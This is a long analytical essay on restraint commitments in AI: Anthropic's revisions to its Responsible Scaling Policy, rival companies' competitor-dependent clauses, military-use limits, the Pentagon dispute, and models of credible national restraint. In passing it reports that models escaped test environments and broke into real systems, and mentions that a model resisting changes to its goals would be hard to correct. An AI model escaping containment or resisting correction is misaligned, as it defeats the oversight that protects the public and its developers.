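But an interceptor that can hit an accelerating missile can probably hit a satellite, which follows a predictable path. Russia and China objected in May 2025 that Golden Dome would turn space into a battlefield. The administration replies that the system is purely defensive and that both countries have already put weapons in space. Either way, the United States could acquire hundreds of weapons able to destroy satellites without conducting a test that Harris's promise forbids.

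## Restraint commitments by AI companies and governments

In September 2023 Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude AI models, promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. No law required this, and no other AI company had published a policy like it. In February 2026, 29 months later, Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments that mostly depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their safety promises depend on what rivals do, and OpenAI and Google have dropped limits on military work.

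### Anthropic's promise to pause

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a stated level of ability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023. ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

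When Anthropic announced the policy, it acknowledged that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It was blunter in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies. The statement described the rules as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable feature.

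The 2023 policy contained an exception for an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic might have loosened its restrictions, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI. The policy's example was a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, greatly widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to argue to the US government for regulation. An ordinary competitor moving quickly could meet this condition, so the promise to pause already depended on rivals' behavior sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it.

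The table gives the other main changes in the 2.x versions, from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided no longer triggers ASL-3 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
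| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | None |

Some of these changes came just before the old rule would have taken effect. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, two months after version 2.1 and in the same month as version 2.2. It argued that excluding insiders from the standard hardly affected the risk, because the danger at ASL-3 came from many users getting past a model's safeguards, and few employees could steal a model. That is a reasonable argument about biological weapons, but the change still made the standard easier to meet.

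Anthropic also relaxed rules that it had failed to follow. In 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed some tests to show the required safety margin. Version 2.0 of its policy lengthened the interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin. The lapses were minor, and outsiders might never have learned of them if the company had not disclosed them.

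### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before 3.0, still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language and separated what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. It had also committed, at higher levels of capability, to security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, but this is now only a recommendation for the industry.

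In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals. It describes these goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, and it has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed a system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early.

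The company's main reason for the rewrite is a collective-action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. That could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused.

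Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced version 3.0. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge while slower laboratory studies gave no clear answer. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to build, and Anthropic cited the think tank RAND, which considers its own highest security standard "currently not possible".

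Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others did not, had "not yet arisen". It changed the rule before the rule could bind it, much as Finland and the Baltic states left the landmine treaty before a war could prevent them from withdrawing. But its models were getting close to the higher levels. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic said that its newest model did not cross the next threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

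A weakness of the collective-action argument is that every developer can use it. If each of five companies refuses to pause because the other four would continue, all five continue, even if all would prefer to stop together. Williams and Freund accept the problem is real but say that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have led governments to act, whereas a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead will not have the same effect.

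Williams and Freund still came to see Anthropic's rewrite more favourably than they had at first. A threshold that triggers a ruinously expensive pause gives a company a reason to deny that it has reached the threshold. They preferred that Anthropic admit in advance what it would not do, rather than keep the promise and use its escape clause when the time came.

### The three commitments that depend on competitors

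Appendix A of the new policy still requires the company to delay in certain situations. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay until it can. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
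| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of the same kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The collective-action argument predicts that situation, and it is when a company would lose the most by keeping a promise to pause. The second commitment is also harder to trigger the more competitors there are, because all of them must have strong safeguards and Anthropic must know that they do. If four rivals are close to such a model and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, all four will have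 them only about a quarter of the time.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also depended on what rivals did. Under version 2.0, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if its competitors were lax. It now starts with weaker safeguards and must strengthen them if competitors are strict or if it has a clear lead. As a result, the policy no longer requires caution when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing. Version 3.1 added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, which leaves the choice to the company.

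When Anthropic last updated the policy's web page, on 2 December, the current version was 3.4, dated July 2026. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that appoints most of the board. The trust cannot veto changes. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Under these arrangements, the policy is about as easy to change as a cabinet decision.

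Outside enforcement of these commitments is limited. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but a developer can revise its framework if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic meets this requirement with a separate document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

### Whether the promise was unconditional

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, argues that nobody should have thought the policy was permanent, because it always allowed revision. Anthropic had called it a living document, and each version contained a procedure for amending it. But Karnofsky describes the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause as the biggest change in the new version.

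Critics reply that Anthropic had presented the promise as unconditional. In its public statements, the company stressed the word "unilaterally" and the commitment to pause, while the exception for competitors was in a footnote. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic made the commitment look more binding than it was, and add that the company did not correct that impression.

Karnofsky is right that Anthropic broke no rule by rewriting its policy, but the right to amend a promise doesn't determine what the promise originally meant. In 2023 Anthropic told outsiders that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did, except in an extreme emergency. That is the best evidence of what it had promised. By that standard, Anthropic narrowed the promise in 2024 and abandoned it in 2026, openly and with reasons.

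### A threshold met and a six-week delay

Anthropic's threshold for automated research soon became important. A model would cross it if it could replace all the company's researchers at no more than five times their cost. The company would also count the threshold as met if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the speed, one year would bring two years of progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

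Version 3.4 clarified that the overall pace of progress has to rise for the threshold to be met. If AI tools doubled the speed of research but a chip shortage halved it again, progress would be twice as fast as without the tools. The threshold still would not be met, because Anthropic means it to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. Critics could fairly call the clarification a redefinition in a technical document, though the company did not use it to avoid the threshold for long.

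Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. A document published the day before said that Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, had probably not crossed the threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already found it plausible that the company's models crossed it by mid-July, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It calculated that the company's confidential figures implied progress 1.97 times as fast as before, just short of a doubling. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

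Under the 2.x versions, AI that dramatically accelerated progress would have required security against theft by states. Under Appendix A, meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to delay only if it is clearly ahead or all its rivals are careful. Neither seems to be true. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

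On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main aims were to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

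*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release. Amodei's essay seems to describe separate measures. Besides the training delay, Anthropic had postponed some launches until it could detect misuse better, and had restricted its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

The decision resembles Eisenhower's in December 1959, when he dropped his promise not to test nuclear weapons but continued to observe the moratorium. Anthropic likewise no longer had a duty to pause, but it slowed down when it judged that worthwhile. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone, so the delay is some evidence against his reading. But the delay was short, and Anthropic chose its length and the test for ending it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier,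 Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for laws that would slow every American developer.

Pressure on Anthropic had also shifted toward restraint. Over the summer, models from several companies had escaped their test environments and in some cases broken into real systems. Voters had turned against the industry in the November midterm elections. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies, and says Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. The delay therefore seems to have done little harm to Anthropic's standing with investors, so it is weaker evidence of how the company would act if restraint were expensive.

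### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI, in April 2025. The revision lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Three months before the revision, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap model that came close to OpenAI's best. The timing suggests that competition mattered, though OpenAI did not say that DeepSeek was the reason.

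Google DeepMind added a broader condition to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. Its own adoption of the framework might therefore depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic made a similar argument a year later.

| Company | What a rival has to do | Effect on the company's own safeguards |
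|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fall well behind, or take strong precautions | They must become stronger |
| OpenAI | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | They may become weaker, after a public announcement |
| Google DeepMind | Fail to adopt similar protocols | The company may not adopt some of them |

OpenAI's clause is the easiest of these for outsiders to check because the company must announce when it uses the clause. Google DeepMind's clause does not require an announcement or specify how many rivals must fall short, or by how much. The companies' own leaders decide whether the conditions have been met.

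All three companies were among the sixteen AI companies that had made a stronger promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The pledge makes no exception for cases where competitors are careless, and the governments that hosted the summit cannot enforce it.

### Company limits on military work

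Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. On 10 January it removed those words without drawing attention to the change, which the news site *The Intercept* noticed two days later. OpenAI kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or injure people. It said it wanted clearer rules and that its mission allowed for some national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was already developing with the Pentagon. In December 2024 it agreed to help the arms company Anduril defend against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

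OpenAI dropped the ban without any rival having to threaten it. A customer with a large budget wanted the product, and management could change the policy by editing a web page, without outside consent. The company's remaining ban on developing weapons also became harder to interpret, because a system that helps shoot down drones protects soldiers but is also part of a weapon.

Google's pledge had a firmer basis. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as training and cybersecurity.

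On 4 February 2025 Google removed both exclusions. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition for leadership. They argued that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but no longer lists anything it will refuse to build.

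Google's 2018 pledge lasted more than six years, partly because employees had enough leverage to deter the company from breaking it. By 2025 that leverage was weaker. Google had dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after protests against its work for the Israeli government, and its competitors were winning defence contracts. Employees can in effect veto a decision when skilled staff are scarce and ready to leave, but they have no formal vote, so this protection can disappear without any change to the rules.

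### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic took the opposite course to Google, and the US government punished it for doing so. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million and gave similar contracts to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Claude was already in use on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

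On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write permission for "any lawful use" into its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the evening of the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, the department might cancel the contract, force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act, or declare it a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage.

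Amodei answered on the 26th that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He argued that AI could assemble scattered data, much of which the government can legally buy, into a detailed picture of any citizen's life, and that the law had not caught up. He objected more narrowly to fully autonomous weapons, allowing that they might one day be critical to national defence, but he thought present models were too unreliable and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He also pointed out that the department was threatening to ban Claude because it was dangerous while also threatening to seize it because it was necessary.

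The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a contractor deciding how the armed forces could use a product they had bought. Commanders might need the system in an emergency that the contract did not provide for, and elected officials, unlike a company, answer to voters for such decisions. This argument is serious, but it leaves open why the department was so determined to remove two limits that it said it had no wish to cross.

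On 27 February President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some of them up to six months to phase the products out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day, and the department confirmed it in writing the following week. The government had never publicly applied that label to an American company.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked Trump's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It gave more weight to the military's control over its suppliers during a war than to one company's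 financial losses. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work for other agencies.

Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal included the same two principles. But the contract language OpenAI published allowed all lawful uses. It barred the system from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen part of that limit by changing its own policy. Altman later conceded the deal had looked rushed, and OpenAI added an explicit ban on deliberately using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

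Anthropic kept its limits on military use in the same week that it gave up its promise to pause. No public evidence shows that one decision caused the other, and the safety policy does not cover military contracts. A pause would have affected everything the company sold and every model it planned, and its leaders thought it might make the world less safe. The dispute with the Pentagon, by contrast, threatened one part of the business, over limits that many employees and customers supported. Anthropic's leaders could also keep those limits without knowing anything about their competitors. The episode is good evidence that a company can keep a promise under threat from a government, but OpenAI's agreement gave the Pentagon another supplier within a day.

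### Government pledges on military AI

The policy behind OpenAI's contract clause is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every attack, though people often describe it that way. A weapon can choose its own targets if senior officials approve it before development and again before the military fields it. Some defensive systems do not need that review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it for others when the military need is urgent.

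The Pentagon's leaders can rewrite the directive without Congress. The 2023 revision came as both sides in Ukraine were using large numbers of drones, and it mostly clarified who had to approve what. The directive was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI's contract cited it. Because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, the Pentagon can permit more autonomy as enemies build faster weapons and still say it is following the directive. Japan's standard of the "minimum necessary" force is flexible in the same way.

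Governments have made clearer commitments on nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time China had joined the United States in such a statement. Neither government had to give anything up, since no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine.

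The Lima statement is not a treaty and has no inspections. Either president could abandon it with another statement, though neither government is known to have done so. It covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A computer that identifies incoming missiles and recommends a reply could leave a leader with a few minutes and one plausible choice, and both governments could still say that a human was in control. The early-warning systems that China is building make this gap more important.

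Wider promises have attracted less support. In February 2026, at a summit on military AI in Spain, the United States and China both declined to sign a declaration that 35 other countries endorsed. In September, the White House announced a hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. The hotline may help the two countries handle an accident, but it does not limit what either can build.

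### The request to pause cryptography research

*The New York Times* reported that in early December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' models had found weaknesses in cryptography, which the companies had reported to the government. Cryptography protects bank payments and military communications, so publishing an attack before people can replace a vulnerable system could do great harm.

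OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause or promise to stop looking for more weaknesses.

Because the NSA made a request, the companies could decide how much of it to accept, and they can change their minds later. They had reasons to cooperate, since the government regulates them and buys from them, and a leak could have ruined their reputations. The agency's motives are also mixed, because keeping new weaknesses secret can help it both protect American communications and break foreign codes.

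The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If another group finds the same weakness and keeps it secret, a pause in America would give defenders less warning. Supporters of a pause can answer that each new finding adds to what a thief could steal from the companies, and that engineers need time to replace systems already in use. Restricting access reduces the risk of theft without stopping the research, but outsiders cannot check how well the companies restrict it.

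## How far the military record applies to frontier AI

A promise not to build a more capable AI system is different from a promise not to use one against others. Anthropic's old pledge to pause training was about building, while its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans was about use. A government could make either promise, or make both and break only one.

The nuclear test moratoriums are the closest military match for a promise not to build frontier AI, because both require giving something up every year. The American renunciation of biological weapons is also similar, and the secret Soviet programme shows how easily a rival can go on building when nobody can inspect its laboratories. No-first-use pledges are more like a promise not to use AI against others, because they leave the weapons in place. Article 9 of Japan's constitution contains both kinds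 of promise. Japan gave up the ban on having armed forces within a decade, but its limits on fighting abroad lasted much longer.

### Promising not to use overwhelming power

A government that builds very powerful AI and promises not to abuse it wants its rivals to believe it will keep that promise once they can no longer stop it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could earn that trust. They consider whether AI might give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every field indefinitely. They think it far from clear that this is possible, but a rival might fear it enough to attack first. By restraint they mean that the United States would not threaten another country's survival even if its AI made that easy. The aim is to protect Americans from a preventive war.

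They apply the four kinds of costly signal that Quek distinguished, and find a weakness in each.

| Signal | Example for AI | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty | Voters may forgive a breach that benefits them, and rivals may be too weak to punish it |
| Sunk cost | Money spent on making AI models obey written limits | An aggressive government would spend it too |
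| Installment cost | Continued spending on the same work | The same |
| Reducible cost | Assets that a third party holds and the United States forfeits if it breaks its word | The sum may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer |

A sunk cost such as mobilising troops can show that a government is serious, because one that didn't mean to fight would rather save the money. In Patell and Guest's model, however, an aggressive government has even more reason to pay for a show of restraint than a peaceful one. Both want to avoid a preventive war, and the aggressive one also expects to dominate its rivals later if it can keep the peace until then. A rival therefore learns nothing about a government's intentions from this spending.

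Two problems run through their analysis. The power shift problem is that future gains may exceed any penalty a government can arrange today. In the model, an aggressive government keeps its promise only if

$$V_D \le m,$$

where $V_D$ is what it would gain from domination and $m$ is the penalty for breaking its word. This is a version of the keep-or-break condition, with a gain that could be enormous. Ordinary audience costs also depend on other countries having a later chance to retaliate, which a dominant state might take away from them.

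The type shift problem is that leaders and their aims change. Let $p$ be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains its advantage, $c$ the cost of a preventive war to the rival, and $V_B$ what the rival would lose under domination. The rival holds back only if

$$p \le c / V_B.$$

If a rival would lose 20 from a war and 200 from being dominated (invented figures), it will tolerate at most a 10 per cent risk of domination. That standard is hard for the United States to meet, because it elects a president every four years, and every president since 2004 has changed its policy on landmines.

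The two problems are related. If the penalty is large enough to stop even an aggressive government, it hardly matters who wins the next election. A change of leaders is dangerous if the promise depends on good intentions, or if the new leaders value domination more than anyone expected when the penalty was set.

### Removing the option altogether

Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make the forbidden act very difficult or impossible. The United States could build AI that lacks the abilities needed for domination, or AI that refuses to help with it even if the government orders it to. A rival that could confirm this would not need to trust future presidents to keep the commitment.

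Nobody can currently offer such a guarantee. Users can still get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals. An AI good at ordinary science might also invent a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits. Engineers could try to make each model pass its limits on to the next, but a model that resists changes to its goals would be hard to correct if those goals turned out to be wrong.

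### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest also propose more ordinary steps for the nearer term. American officials could discuss their intentions regularly with rivals. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of caring about other countries' sovereignty, and the government could audit its own use of AI. The Pentagon could stop placing AI-derived weapons in "waived" secret programmes, which only a few senior members and staff of Congress may hear about.

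They also suggest that a president should have to consult Congress before a first strike, which they define as an attack, nuclear or not, meant to prevent retaliation. Such a rule would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-directed attack might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. The rules on covert action also have gaps. A president must normally tell the intelligence committees before such an operation begins, but the exceptions could keep most of their members uninformed indefinitely.

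This proposal has the best support in the military record, because Germany has kept its rule that parliament must approve armed deployments. But German judges enforce that rule against the government, while Patell and Guest ask at minimum only for consultation. Some of their measures could also backfire. If the United States suddenly announced limits on AI-derived weapons, a rival might conclude that the United States was about to acquire them.

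Patell and Guest's bolder ideas would impose real penalties. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could build weapons that can fire only after an attack, or systems that automatically disable important American assets if they detect an American first strike. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today, and they are not sure it should.

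They judge that no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. Restraint is hardest to demonstrate if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. It is easier to demonstrate if the rival is unsure, because the United States then only has to make the danger seem too small to justify a war, and only until the rival catches up.

### A promise whose penalty stays the same

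A promise becomes harder to keep as the gain from breaking it grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries have each kept a promise to stop building more capable AI. Either country would lose 10 in reputation and trade by breaking it, whatever the year. The gain from breaking it starts at 2 and doubles each year as the technology becomes more powerful.

| Year | Gain if the rival does not respond | Gain if the rival resumes too |
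|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 16 |

If the rival does not respond, a country keeps its promise for three years and breaks it in the fourth, when the gain of 16 exceeds the penalty of 10. Doubling the penalty to 20 would delay the break by only one year. A rival can make the same calculation at the start, so it may begin preparing long before the country breaks its promise.

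**Verification** matters because a country faces the penalty only if it is caught. If outsiders have a 30 per cent chance of noticing a breach, the expected penalty is only 3, and cheating is worthwhile from the second year. If inspectors raise that chance to 90 per cent, the expected penalty is 9 and the promise again lasts three years. Better inspection prevents early cheating, but if the gain keeps growing, it will eventually exceed a fixed penalty.

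**Reciprocity** can make the promise last longer. The last column shows what happens if the rival notices a breach and resumes its own work, wiping out three quarters of the gain from breaking the promise. The promise then lasts until the sixth year. If the rival could wipe out the whole gain, there would never be an advantage in breaking the promise, however powerful AI became. But reciprocity works only while the rival can still catch up.

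**An independent veto** means that another body must agree before the leader can break the promise, while the gain and penalty stay the same. The leader wants to break it from the fourth year. If the other body has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing each year, the promise has about an even chance of surviving to the end of the sixth year ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). In reality the veto would probably weaken as the temptation grew, and a leader might replace the people who hold it, as Shinzo Abe did at the Cabinet Legislation Bureau.

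### Commercial value and speed

No American company lost customers when Nixon gave up germ weapons, but a company that stops building better AI may lose them within months, and its country may also lose a military advantage. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable. States have widely given up chemical weapons but not nuclear ones, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are more useful to them. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity, and a ban on all military AI to a 19th-century agreement not to industrialise. Bans on particular uses seem more realistic to them.

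This difference mainly affects promises not to build. A company that refuses one military use can still sell its models for other uses. Even a company that pauses training can still earn income by improving and selling products based on its existing models.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did, while negotiations are as slow as ever. Agreements on new technology can go out of date before anyone breaks them. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of the ban on poison gas before the First World War. It covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany could say it had followed the text when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres.

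A limit on computing power would have a similar weakness. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. If the leading country paused, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power would need about 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to catch up, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Progress might slow during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or speed up as AI did more of the research. Either way, a legal limit on computing power would have to fall over time to keep the same effect.

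### What outsiders can see

As with nuclear weapons, a promise not to build a frontier model is easier to check than a promise not to use one. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and equipment from a handful of suppliers, while running a finished model takes much less. Work on better algorithms is the hardest to detect because a small team can do it, though the team still needs some chips for experiments.

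Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, they used neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI, because researchers cannot yet examine a model's inner workings and reach conclusions that other experts would accept. Lamberth and Scharre add that a state could change its software after the inspectors left. They suggest banning things people can see. A ban on all small armed drones, for instance, would be easier to check than a ban on only those with advanced software.

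Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks a large group of countries could use chip controls to be reasonably confident in a pause for at least a few years. He is much more doubtful about a pause lasting decades. To be sure that nobody was secretly improving algorithms, governments would need a degree of surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

He also describes an obstacle that test bans do not have. A useful pause needs a way to approve new systems once they are safe, and an inspector may have to see a developer's most valuable secrets to judge whether they are. Within one country, a regulator can keep those secrets from competitors. An international body with American and Chinese staff would find this much harder, and any leak could help a secret project. Two countries might therefore be able to verify that both have stopped but be unable to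 agree on when either may start again.

Patell and Guest's guarantees would be even harder to verify, because a rival would have to confirm both that every known American system was safe and that no unknown one existed. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal had a narrower aim. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company wanted developers to be able to confirm that rivals around the world had stopped or slowed, so that nobody could use a slowdown to get ahead in secret.

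*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, concludes that a coordinated pause will fail because Washington and Beijing lack the trust it requires. It recommends limits that each side would want whatever the other did, such as human approval for lethal force and a crisis hotline. Such limits are easier to keep than a pause, but they may not stay in each side's interest. For example, a commander who is losing to faster machines may decide that waiting for human approval is more dangerous than acting without it.

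### Companies as the ones who promise

The most hopeful difference between AI and weapons is probably that a government can hold companies to their commitments, while no higher authority can hold a government to its own. Carlsmith compares AI rules to aviation safety, where a regulator approves aircraft that competing firms build. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' article reports that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. If American companies each fear that the others would continue, a law could stop them all at once, but it would not bind developers in China.

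Antitrust law can also be an obstacle for AI companies, though it never was for governments negotiating a test ban. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competing companies might violate it by agreeing to stop work. Anthropic seems to have noticed the problem, since in September it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down together (Fortune, 2026). A company that stops on its own should face less legal risk because it needs no agreement.

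A company's promise may not reassure a foreign government either. Patell and Guest cite a study which found that, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. The Chinese government would have good reason to ask whether the US government could override any limit an American developer set for itself, especially after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

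### Whether a lapse can be reversed

A country that breaks a test moratorium can stop testing again, although it keeps what it learned. A developer that trains a forbidden model can also delete it, but only while no one else has a copy. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked onto a public website in 2023, and Lamberth and Scharre report that an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared 14 months after the original. Once other people have copies, the developer achieves very little by renewing its promise.

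A pause is easier to reverse. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that people are unlikely to forget a technology this useful, so there is little risk of a halt lasting far too long. The test moratorium supports her only in part. It has lasted for decades, but laboratories found other ways to do much of the work. Carlsmith worries more than Grace does about delay, because it would also postpone the help that safe AI could give against disease and other disasters. Even so, he thinks a few years' delay would be worthwhile if it meaningfully reduced the risk of catastrophe.

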